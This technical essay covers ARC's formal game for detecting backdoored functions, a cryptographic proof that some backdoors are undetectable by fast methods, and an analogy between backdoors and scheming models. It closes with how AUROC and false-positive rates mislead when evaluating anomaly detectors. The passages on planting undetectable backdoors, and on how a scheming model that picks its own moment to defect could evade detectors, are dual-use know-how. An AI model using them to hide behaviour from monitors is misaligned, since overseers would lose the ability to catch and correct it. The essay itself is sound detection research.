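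But the order of moves still matters. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence that adds random noise to each input before the model classifies it, which can drown out the small change that activates a backdoor. The defender needs to know roughly how large that change is, so an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that responds to a larger change.

ARC therefore wanted the defender to commit to an algorithm first. If defenders reliably won under this rule, ARC would take it as real evidence that we can distinguish mechanisms inside a model. Erik Jenner and his collaborators suggested similar experiments. For example, one could fine-tune a model to evade a particular detector, or penalise a model whenever a detector flags it and check whether it stops misbehaving or only learns to evade detection. They thought many such tests would be harder than some applications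 require, but useful as conservative checks.

### The rules

Christiano and colleagues turned the proposal into a formal game about a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that take a string of $n$ bits and output 0 or 1. The class could contain, for example, every function that a certain kind of network can compute. The defender first commits to a detection strategy, and then:

1. The attacker, who knows the strategy, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
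2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or flags what it received.

The backdoored function has to satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big) \leq \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

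The backdoored function may differ from the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and the trigger must be one of them. If the attacker breaks this rule, the defender wins that round. Otherwise the defender wins by accepting the original function or flagging the backdoored one, which blind guessing achieves half the time. A class of functions is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

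The defender sees the input, the output and a full description of the function it received, and it knows $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. It can also draw any number of examples from $\mathcal{D}$, but their labels come from the function it received. These examples serve as the trusted set, and if the function is backdoored, up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them have altered labels.

### A lock with one code

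A small class of functions shows why the trigger has to be random. Suppose a lock accepts exactly one of 1,024 ten-bit codes. Each function in the class represents one such lock, and outputs 1 for its own code and 0 for the rest. All codes are equally likely as inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.002. Two locks with different codes disagree on two of the 1,024 inputs, a fraction just under $\varepsilon$.

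Suppose the attacker chooses the lock that accepts code 300, and the random trigger is 712. The original lock rejects 712, so the backdoored lock must accept it, and the only lock in the class that does so accepts nothing else. The defender therefore receives either the original lock with a random input, which it almost certainly rejects, or the backdoored lock with 712, the one code it accepts. A defender who flags every accepted input raises a false alarm only if the random input is 300. They miss the backdoor only if the trigger is 300, because the attacker then switches to a lock with some other code, which rejects 300. Each error has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the defender wins 99.9% of the time.

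If the attacker chooses the trigger, the defender can only guess. The attacker starts with a lock that has a random code, uses that code as the trigger, and then switches to a lock with another random code. In the backdoored case, the defender receives a lock with a random code and an unrelated input that the lock rejects. The ordinary case looks the same, apart from rare coincidences that the attacker can imitate. The same strategy also works if the trigger is random but the attacker sees it before choosing the original function.

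| Order of moves | Attacker's best play | Defender wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original function, random trigger, backdoored function | Make the lock accept the trigger | 99.9% |
| Original function, trigger of the attacker's choice, backdoored function | Make the lock reject its old code | 50% |
| Random trigger, original function, backdoored function | Start with a lock that accepts the trigger, then make it reject the trigger | 50% |

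In the last two rows, the attacker removes an exception instead of adding one. Neither function is inherently the "normal" one, but the prescribed order of moves distinguishes them.

The attacker also controls the distribution. If code 300 appeared in half of the inputs, flagging every accepted input would cause frequent false alarms. But the defender would see from the examples that the code was common, and moving it would then change at least half of the outputs, far above the limit.

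### With unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon$ and the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Our locks have a VC dimension of 1, because a lock can accept or reject any single code but no lock accepts two. Locks that accept any set of up to ten codes have a VC dimension of 10. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly similar to the number of parameters.

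Christiano and colleagues proved that for a class of VC dimension $d$, the defender can win with probability at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$, and that no defender can guarantee more than $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$, as long as these figures are above one half. The defender can therefore win almost always if $\varepsilon$ is small compared to $1/d$. For a VC dimension of 1,000:

| Share of inputs the attacker may alter | Defender can win at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
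|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

In the proof that defence is possible, the defender draws labelled examples, uses them to predict what the original function would have output on the given input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. A known prediction algorithm has an error rate of at most $d/m$ when it uses $m-1$ examples. Using more examples makes the prediction more accurate, but also makes it more likely that some of them have altered labels.

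If $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, then with 200,000 examples the prediction error is at most 0.5%, and the chance that any example has an altered label is at most 20%. A 20% chance is too high for a single prediction, so the defender repeats the procedure with fresh examples and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function it received. Altered labels affect only a minority of the predictions, and with enough repetitions they almost never decide the result.

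The limit on defence comes from an attacker who uses a shattered set of $d$ inputs. The attacker gives $d-1$ of these inputs a probability of $\varepsilon$ each, gives the remaining input the rest of the probability, and labels the $d-1$ inputs at random. If one of the $d-1$ inputs becomes the trigger, the attacker flips its label. The class contains a function for every labelling, so the result is still a random labelling, and the defender can only guess.

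The defender can get nearly the same guarantee without repeated learning. It picks a random function near the one it received, with closer functions more likely, and flags the input if the two functions disagree on it. Christiano and colleagues find this defence more promising than repeated learning for real backdoors, partly because it could be approximated by randomly changing a network's parameters. Functional attribution also changes parameters randomly, but it compares losses instead of outputs.

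### When the defender has to be fast

The prediction algorithm behind the first defence takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied polynomial-time defenders, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$ and of $1/\delta$. A class is efficiently defendable if such a defender can reach any confidence $1-\delta$ once $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold that also shrinks at most polynomially.

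Efficient learning is enough for this. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take labelled examples of any function in it and, with high probability, find a rule that is rarely wrong. The defender can use that algorithm for the predictions and vote as before.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. No fast algorithm can learn a class of $2^n$ completely random functions, since the outputs on some inputs reveal nothing about the others. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal move, and a defender who accepts everything wins. This win is fairly trivial, so Christiano and colleagues extended the class to allow each function one exception, written into its description. The attacker then has a legal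 move, but the defender can read the description and check whether the given input is the exception. The proof assumes that everyone can consult a shared source of random answers, without which the functions would need enormous lookup tables. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace this source, and they know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

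Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is at least much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf $k$ checks deep receives $2^{-k}$ of them. Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves and $\varepsilon$ is below one in 100 million. The defender flags any input that reaches a leaf at least 14 checks deep. Such leaves receive at most 1% of random inputs in total, so false alarms are rare. But the trigger nearly always reaches a deep leaf in the backdoored tree. If its leaf were shallow in both trees, many other inputs would also reach the same two leaves and get altered outputs, which would break the limit.

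This defender looks only at how the tree reached its answer and never runs the tree on another input. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic". The analogous defence for logical formulas, which flags inputs that send a rare combination of values into some gate, can fail. Thomas Read found two formulas that disagree on a single input, although every gate in the altered one receives each possible combination at least an eighth of the time. A detector that checks gates one by one would therefore find nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active, so a defender might succeed by rewriting first.

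Some classes are too rich for any fast defence. Christiano and colleagues proved this, under cryptographic assumptions, for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks. Their proof combines two tools. The first is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, and whose key one can "puncture" at a single input. The punctured key works everywhere else but gives no clue about the output at that input. The second tool is an obfuscator that rewrites programs so that no fast algorithm can distinguish two programs with identical behaviour. The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

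| Program | How it answers on the trigger | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Computes it with the full key | Correct |
| Intermediate | Looks up a stored answer, with the key punctured there | Correct |
| Backdoored | Looks up a stored answer, with the key punctured there | Opposite |

The original and intermediate programs behave identically, so the obfuscator hides the difference between them. The intermediate and backdoored programs store different answers, but without the full key, no fast algorithm can tell which answer is correct. A fast defender therefore does barely better than chance, even though the attacker altered only one input. A defender with unlimited computation would almost always win, so the fast defender is limited by computation rather than by missing information.

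So no fast detector can tell the trigger from an ordinary input to the same backdoored program. This comes close to the counterexample ARC had asked for, in which two mechanisms are clearly distinct (here, a computed answer and a stored exception) but no efficient method can tell them apart.

This attacker writes the program directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that the barrier disappears if information about the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training data. Training on those labels is then a way to learn the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can do the same. Kaneko tested this on four language models with two kinds of secret rule about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it on new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models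 learned it with 85–93% accuracy. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models stayed at about 50%. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

However, Kaneko's defender has labelled triggers, which are unavailable to a detector that must catch the first one. The result shows that such attackers can't hide a rule from defenders who have already collected representative examples of it. This setting is closer to learning from past failures than to online detection.

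### Scheming as a backdoor

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why ARC studied this game. A scheming model and a genuinely cooperative one behave almost identically on training inputs, but differently on rare inputs that suggest the model is no longer in training. The cooperative model corresponds to $f$, the schemer to $f^*$, the training distribution to $\mathcal{D}$, and an input on which the schemer defects to $x^*$. Ordinary training takes the place of an attacker who deliberately plants a backdoor, which amounts to assuming the worst about what training might produce.

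The analogy seems to favour the defender. If the schemer defected on much more than $1/d$ of training inputs, training would probably encounter the bad behaviour and remove it. The Alignment Research Center therefore thinks it reasonable to assume that $\varepsilon$ is small compared to $1/d$, in which case an unlimited defender can win. This argument depends on the amount of training data growing in proportion to the number of parameters.

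The constants weaken this argument. Behaviour that appears on one input in $N$ has about a 37% chance of never coming up in $N$ training inputs. For the theorem to guarantee a 90% win rate at $\varepsilon = 1/N$, $N$ must be at least 150 times the VC dimension. A better proof might lower this figure, but behaviour can survive training without being rare enough to catch.

ARC also doubts that the winning strategies would transfer to scheming models, because a schemer effectively chooses its own trigger. In the game, the trigger is random, so the defender's fresh examples will probably miss it, and the newly learned predictors behave like the original function. A schemer defects when it concludes that the time is right. If a similar training process produced the first schemer, training new models on its outputs might produce more schemers that defect on the same occasion. The new models would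 then all agree with the model under test, and the vote would not detect the defection. Other ways of favouring "normal" functions could also fail, since the process that favours simple and general strategies may itself favour scheming. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of the model that concludes whether it is in training.

The analogy between backdoored models and schemers has another gap when the defender may retrain the model. Fine-tuning on trusted data can remove some backdoors, though Goldwasser and colleagues constructed others that persist through further training. Erik Jenner and his collaborators pointed out that such fine-tuning makes no sense against a schemer, because the model already behaves well on those data. A benchmark that allows fine-tuning may therefore reward a defence that works only because someone trained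 the bad behaviour into the model, and a schemer's bad behaviour need not have arisen that way.

Natural anomalies fit the game poorly too. When a language model writes a scream because a character is excited rather than scared, there is no attacker and no unaltered model to compare it with. The game also requires the backdoored function's output to differ from the original's on the trigger, so it excludes the case where Alice and Bob both say that Tokyo is in the Northern hemisphere, and the vault where real and faked footage look the same. Safe distillation, the simpler case from Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, has the same limit, although it lets the fast model defect on any input.

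Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated program with a punctured key. The Alignment Research Center still takes the impossibility result as a warning, because trained networks are already hard to understand and could hide a mechanism in a looser sense. The proof also suggests a remedy, since a defender with the full key could compute the correct answer on any input and compare it with the program's output. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) draws the lesson that defenders should study the training data and watch the model during training to see when the bad behaviour enters.

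The Alignment Research Center proposed several variants of the game that would replace the random trigger with other constraints:

- The original function has to come from learning on a dataset. If the attacker may also corrupt part of that dataset, this becomes the familiar problem of data poisoning.
- The attacker chooses the trigger, but it must pass a test that is expensive to check. This could represent a schemer waiting for evidence that its overseers can't easily fake.
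- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
- The defender sees the attacker's computation, as a developer can watch a model train.

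## What AUROC measures and hides

In the backdoor game, a defender's score is how often it classifies inputs correctly when normal and triggered inputs are equally common. Most experiments use a detector's anomaly scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, and report the AUROC, which combines the detector's performance at every possible threshold into one number.

### From the curve to the pairs

A ROC curve shows the trade-off between catching anomalies and raising false alarms. If $S_A$ is the score of a random anomalous input and $S_N$ that of a random normal one, each threshold $t$ gives one point on the curve:

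$$\text{TPR}(t) = \Pr(S_A \geq t), \qquad \text{FPR}(t) = \Pr(S_N \geq t)$$

The ROC curve plots the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the ten inputs from the first section were A, A, N, A, A, N, A, N, N, N. Each time the threshold falls past an input, the curve moves up by a fifth if the input is anomalous and right by a fifth if it is normal. The five steps to the right happen at heights of 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, so the area under the curve is 0.2 × 4.2 = 0.84. Counting pairs gave the same figure, 21 out of 25.

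The two calculations agree because the height of the curve at each step to the right is the share of anomalous inputs that score above that particular normal input. The area averages this share over all normal inputs. With continuous scores, where $p_N$ is the density of normal scores,

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}\; d\,\text{FPR} = \int \Pr(S_A > s)\, p_N(s)\, ds = \Pr(S_A > S_N).$$

A tied pair counts as half.

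Researchers like AUROC because it needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the base rate of anomalies. If we replaced each of the five anomalous inputs with nine copies, the detector would rank 189 of 225 pairs correctly, which is still 0.84. Groups whose test sets contain different shares of anomalies can therefore compare results. Only the order of the scores matters, so they can also compare a detector whose scores are activation distances in the hundreds with one whose scores are correlations between −1 and 1.

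### Three detectors with an AUROC of 0.95

Suppose detector A gives 90% of anomalies a higher score than any normal input and can't distinguish the remaining 10% from normal inputs. If we pair each anomaly with each normal input, A scores the anomaly higher in every pair from the first group and in half of the other pairs, so its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

Detector B's scores form two bell curves of equal width, with the mean for anomalous inputs 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for normal inputs. For two such curves $d$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $d = 2.33$, the AUROC is also 0.95.

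A third detector, C, scores 5% of normal inputs above every anomaly and the rest below every anomaly. The high-scoring 5% could be harmless novelties, such as the first prompts dated 2024. C misranks 5% of the pairs of one normal and one anomalous input, so its AUROC is also 0.95.

| False-positive rate | A catches | B catches | C catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 22% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
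| 10% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 100% |

B catches fewer anomalies than A at low false-positive rates, but makes up for this by catching more at rates above about 17%. Few defenders could use a detector that flags a sixth of all normal inputs, but this part of the curve counts fully toward the AUROC. False-positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the area in total.

An AUROC very close to 1 does guarantee something. The curve never falls, so if a detector catches a share $h$ of anomalies at a false-positive rate of $f$, it catches no more than $h$ at any lower rate. The area above the curve is then at least $f(1-h)$, which gives

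$$\text{TPR at } f \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1 - \text{AUROC}}{f}.$$

A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 must catch at least 90% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1%, but at 0.1% that AUROC guarantees nothing. Functional attribution's AUROC of 0.982 on the biography trigger guarantees that it catches at least 64% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 5%, but guarantees nothing at 1%. Quantum entropy's average of 0.936 on Mistral would guarantee nothing at false-positive rates below 6.4%, even if every question set had that score. The actual detection rates could be much higher than these minimums, but they can't be determined from the AUROC alone.

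### Which normal inputs to compare

An AUROC depends on which two groups of inputs are compared as much as it depends on the detector. Mallen and colleagues fitted their detectors to Alice's easy questions but computed the AUROC by comparing Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard ones. If they had compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's easy ones, a detector could have scored well just by recognising hard questions.

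Suppose two detectors' scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A hard question adds 2 to both detectors' scores, but Bob's rule adds 1 to the first detector's score and nothing to the second's.

| Comparison | Responds to difficulty and Bob's rule | Responds to difficulty only |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's hard questions against Alice's hard ones | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Bob's hard questions against Alice's easy ones | 0.98 | 0.92 |
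| Bob's easy questions against Alice's hard ones | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Bob's against Alice's, half of each easy and half hard | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A useless detector looks good in the second row but not in the first. The first row is the right test of whether a detector responds to anything besides difficulty, but a detector in use would receive easy and hard questions together. The last row is closer to that situation, and there the first detector does somewhat worse than in the hard-only comparison, because an easy anomaly often scores below a hard normal question.

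For the same reason, the AUROC for a whole test set is not an average of the AUROCs for its parts. One detector that Johnston and colleagues ran on Mistral averaged 0.846 overall, but 0.841 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.807 where they disagree. The overall figure can exceed both because it also includes pairs with one question of each kind.

### Averages over question sets

The results of Johnston and colleagues look very different when broken down by question set. The first two columns of figures below come from their summary of the best AUROC on each set. In nearly every row, these figures match the best score of any online detector with its layers combined. The last two columns give the combined scores for quantum entropy, their best offline detector.

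| Question set | Best, Mistral 7B | Best, Llama 3.1 8B | Quantum entropy, Mistral 7B | Quantum entropy, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 | not given | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.581 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
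| Hemisphere | 0.952 | 0.583 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Natural language inference | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| SciQ | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.637 | 0.386 |

The best detectors are perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic for both models. On other tasks, results range from near-perfect to poor for Mistral and are mostly close to chance for Llama.

Quantum entropy's average AUROC of 0.791 on Llama hides a large difference between the arithmetic sets and the rest. The detector ranked every pair correctly on the five arithmetic sets and averaged 0.58 on the other five. Its score was close to the overall average only on the sentiment questions. With two arithmetic sets instead of five, the average would have been 0.70 for the same detector and model. On Mistral, quantum entropy averaged 0.89 on the five sets outside arithmetic, so these sets account for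 the whole gap between the two models.

Mallen and colleagues' earlier results also average over base models, with each figure for a question set covering eight models. They reported no significant variation between those models, which gave little reason to expect the later gap between Mistral and Llama 3.1, although the later experiments also used different prompts.

### Models that never learned the quirk

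An AUROC can also be low because the model never learned Bob's rule, which leaves nothing to detect. EleutherAI therefore measured how "quirky" each model had become, using questions on which the two characters should give opposite answers. They put each question to the model once under an Alice-like name and once under a Bob-like name. If $\ell(y \mid c)$ is the loss on answer $y$ when character $c$ appears in the prompt, the two differences of interest are

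$$q_A = \ell(\text{Bob's answer} \mid \text{Alice}) - \ell(\text{Alice's answer} \mid \text{Alice}),$$

$$q_B = \ell(\text{Alice's answer} \mid \text{Bob}) - \ell(\text{Bob's answer} \mid \text{Bob}).$$

$q_A$ and $q_B$ are each positive if the model gives more probability to the right character's answer. Johnston and colleagues averaged the two, whereas EleutherAI's second update took the smaller one. Suppose a model gives Alice's answer a probability of 0.9 under her name, but gives Bob's answer only 0.4 under his. Then $q_A$ is about 2.2 and $q_B$ about −0.4. The average is 0.9, so the model counts as quirky, but the minimum is negative because the model gives Alice's answer more probability even under Bob's name. Llama tended to err in this direction, giving more weight to Alice's answers on Bob's prompts than to Bob's answers on Alice's prompts. This bias was stronger than Mistral's.

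By the stricter measure, Llama failed to learn the quirk on SciQ, natural language inference and the hemisphere questions. The paper lists SciQ, hemisphere and authors as Llama's failures when it describes the fine-tuning, and adds natural language inference when it discusses the results. Mistral failed on modular addition and authors.

Johnston and colleagues wrote that they left such failures out of their results. But apart from authors, the failed sets appear in their breakdown, and the averages for quantum entropy match the means over all the sets in the table above. Leaving the failures out would change Llama's average considerably:

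| Question sets included | Quantum entropy's average on Llama |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0.791 |
| Without SciQ and hemisphere | 0.862 |
| Also without natural language inference | 0.904 |

On Mistral, leaving out modular addition would lower the average slightly, from 0.936 to 0.928. The results of Mallen and colleagues also depend on which datasets are included. Without the capitals, SciQ and authors datasets, where the quirk was weak, the average for one of their two best detectors rises from 0.95 to 0.999, so it misranks about one pair in 800 instead of one in 20.

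A detector shouldn't lose points for missing an anomaly that doesn't exist, so the higher averages better describe its performance on models that do behave differently. But a defender with a new model doesn't know how strongly it has learned any anomalous behaviour, and weak anomalies may still matter. Excluding sets after seeing how the models behaved also makes the benchmark easier if strongly learned behaviour is easier to detect.

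EleutherAI found that detection was often better where the model had learned a stronger quirk. The correlation was significant on Llama, less so on Mistral. There were exceptions: detection was poor on the sentiment questions despite a strong quirk, and near-perfect on Mistral's modular addition despite a weak one. Llama also learned the quirk on Population, where no detector did much better than chance, so low quirkiness can't explain the poor detection there.

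Training Llama for longer would probably not have made it quirkier. EleutherAI had already trained each model until its loss on held-out examples began to rise, then kept the version with the lowest loss. Llama also had a lower held-out loss than Mistral on most question sets. It was less confident on the sets outside arithmetic, whereas Mistral was more often confidently wrong. Perhaps more capable models are harder to monitor in this way, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

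### Choosing a layer with the answers in hand

Most of these detectors produce a separate score at every layer, and the AUROC can vary greatly between layers. On Llama's sentiment questions, one detector based on attribution patching had an AUROC of 0.809 at layer 31. Its average over individual layers was 0.441, and when Johnston and colleagues combined the layers into one score, the AUROC was 0.322. The detector would be fairly good if it used only layer 31, but finding that layer requires labelled anomalies.

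Johnston and colleagues seem to have chosen one "best" layer per detector for all the question sets together, although they describe the "best" column as the highest AUROC on each set from any layer or from the combined score. Each detector has the same best layer on every set, and on addition the detector above scores 0.838 at its "best" layer but averages 0.872 over all layers. Using one layer for all sets favours the detectors less than choosing a new layer for each set, but the choice still appears to rely on the test labels.

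Part of the gain from such a choice can be luck. With 100 normal and 100 anomalous test inputs, the AUROC of a useless detector varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 32 independent useless layers would score about 0.58 on average, or about 0.53 with 1,000 inputs of each kind. Real layers are not independent, which reduces the effect. A layer may also really work well on one question set and badly on the next, and larger test sets don't fix that.

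An experimenter with labels can also check whether high or low scores indicate an anomaly. On Mistral's sentiment questions, a detector that rephrases the prompt and measures how much the answer changes had an AUROC of 0.298. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.702, but a defender without labels has no way to know that low scores are the suspicious ones on these questions.

Researchers can avoid using the labels in several ways. Mallen and colleagues combined all layers into one reading, so they had no layer to choose. For the related task of reading the true answer from a model's activations, they chose the earliest layer that got at least 95% of the best layer's margin above chance on held-out examples of the kind used for training, a rule that a defender could also apply. EleutherAI found that the choice of layer made particularly little difference to detectors based on the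 accuracy of small classifiers inside the network. It also developed its methods on Mistral and kept Llama 3.1 aside. The drop on Llama might partly reflect methods that suited Mistral too closely, but the choice of method is unlikely to be the main reason, since all of them did poorly outside arithmetic.

### The argument from membership inference

Researchers who study training-data privacy have already debated AUROC at length. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) argued that most earlier papers had evaluated these attacks poorly.

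Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks on users' privacy. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously violates some people's privacy and the second is practically useless. They put the AUROC of an attack like the first at about 0.51. Counting pairs gives 0.5005, which is even closer to chance and strengthens their point.

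They also tested a real attack that guesses "member" when the model's loss on an example is low. On an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time when half of the examples were members. This average does not show that the attack was good at recognising non-members. Among the 1% of examples with the highest losses, it was always right that the example was not a member. Among the 1% with the lowest losses, where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. At false-positive rates below 20%, it did no better than chance.

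The choice of measure can also change which of two methods ranks higher. Carlini and colleagues cite one attack with 59.5% accuracy that fails completely at low false-positive rates, and another with 53.5% accuracy that does better at those rates. They recommend plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which makes the low rates visible, and reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They prefer this to precision, the share of flagged examples that are members, because precision depends on a base rate that is often unknown.

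*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) warns that an attack that discriminates adequately on average may still be unsuitable for auditing if most of its positive findings are unsupported. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses AUROC as a supplement for comparison with older work. Its main measures are the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates and the partial AUROC, which counts only the area under the low-false-positive part of the curve.

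The argument partly carries over to anomaly detection. A defender who has to investigate every flag also needs a low false-positive rate. But a privacy attack succeeds if it confidently identifies one member in 1,000, whereas a detector that catches only one takeover attempt in 1,000 fails, because a single missed anomaly may be catastrophic. Anomaly detection therefore needs a high true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is a stricter standard.

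By the same argument, a low AUROC doesn't prove that a detector is useless. The best score on Population with Llama was 0.581. A detector that caught 16% of anomalies with no false alarms and guessed at random on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.58, and so would one that was slightly better than chance on every input. The first detector could be worth running alongside other defences.

### When AUROC is the better choice

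Low false-positive rates are hard to measure. With 500 normal test inputs, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to half an input. With 10,000, the ten highest-scoring normal inputs set the threshold, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18% by chance. For detector B, that means a true-positive rate between 17% and 28%. Its AUROC, measured on 500 normal and 500 anomalous inputs, would have a standard error below 0.01 because it uses all 250,000 pairs.

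The same problem occurs in membership inference. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* re-examines LiRA, the attack that Carlini and colleagues proposed. At extremely low false-positive rates, the set of examples LiRA flagged as vulnerable was hard to reproduce across runs, though its ranking of examples was more stable.

Pooling data to get enough normal inputs can also hide variation in the false-positive rate. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan et al., 2026) showed that when researchers pool scores from many individuals to reach a very low false-positive rate, the rate for each individual can differ from the pooled one. The same could happen with question sets. If a detector flags 1% of normal inputs on one set and none on nine others of equal size, the pooled rate is 0.1%, but anyone who uses the model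 only for the first kind of question gets false alarms at ten times that rate.

AUROC is also more sensitive to progress while detectors are weak. If a new method moves the two bell curves from half a standard deviation apart to a full one, the AUROC rises from 0.64 to 0.76. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 1.8%. Out of 500 anomalies, the detector then catches about nine instead of two, an improvement that a researcher could easily mistake for noise.

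The empirical programme that Erik Jenner and his collaborators proposed relies on gradually harder benchmarks. A stable ranking is more useful for deciding which of two early methods to develop further than an unreliable estimate of performance at a threshold no one plans to use yet. AUROC provides that ranking if researchers report it for each question set and fix the layer in advance. Publishing the individual scores as well would take little effort and let others plot the whole ROC curve.

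## False-positive rates, thresholds and base rates

To act on a ranking of inputs, someone must choose a threshold. The right choice depends on what a flag triggers, because error rates that are harmless in one use can be disastrous in another. Johnston and colleagues want to investigate or discard suspicious training examples. ARC considers rejecting a plan, sending an unfamiliar situation to human overseers, and shutting a system down to retrain it.

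| What a flag triggers | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Tolerable false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding a training example | One harmless example | One more bad example in training | Several percent |
| A closer audit | A reviewer's time | The harm an audit would have prevented | Whatever the reviewers can keep up with |
| Rejecting a plan | One usable plan | Possibly the diamond | Half or more, if plans are plentiful |
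| Shutting a system down | An outage, which may itself be dangerous | Possibly a takeover | Far below one in the number of inputs per day |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, a developer filtering a million training examples would discard about 50,000 harmless ones. That is usually acceptable, unless the detector mostly flags hard examples and so removes the ones most useful for training.

When a detector screens plans, missed tampering matters much more than false alarms. Suppose the vault's AI offers 1,000 plans, of which 10 involve tampering. A detector that flags 99% of the tampering plans and half of the honest ones leaves 495 honest plans and, on average, 0.1 tampering plans. If the owner picks one of these at random, the risk of tampering is about 0.02%. A detector that flags 60% of the tampering plans and 1% of the honest ones leaves about 980 honest plans and four tampering ones, for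 a risk of about 0.4%. The owner should prefer the first detector, even though it wrongly rejects 495 plans, as long as the remaining plans are good enough. They may not be if the rejected plans include every new kind of defence.

A detector that triggers shutdowns needs a very low false-positive rate, even if it misses more anomalies as a result. If a system handles a million inputs a day and stops at every flag, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would cause about 100 false shutdowns a day. Limiting them to one a month would require a rate of about one in 30 million.

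### Few anomalies among many inputs

When anomalies are rare, even a low false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. If a share $r$ of all inputs is anomalous, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{r\,\text{TPR}}{r\,\text{TPR} + (1-r)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose a system handles one million inputs, 100 of them anomalous, and a detector catches 90 of those. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

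Now suppose a review team can check only 500 flags. If it picks them at random, the number of anomalies it finds depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Anomalies flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Anomalies found in 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% | 4 or 5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% | 41 |
| 0.041% | 410 | 90 | 18% | 90 |

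The table keeps the number of flagged anomalies at 90 to isolate the effect of false alarms. In practice, a detector usually catches fewer anomalies as the threshold rises. The team could check the 500 highest-scoring inputs instead of a random selection. With the bell-curve detector from the previous section, which had an AUROC of 0.95, those 500 would include only about 17 of the 100 anomalies.

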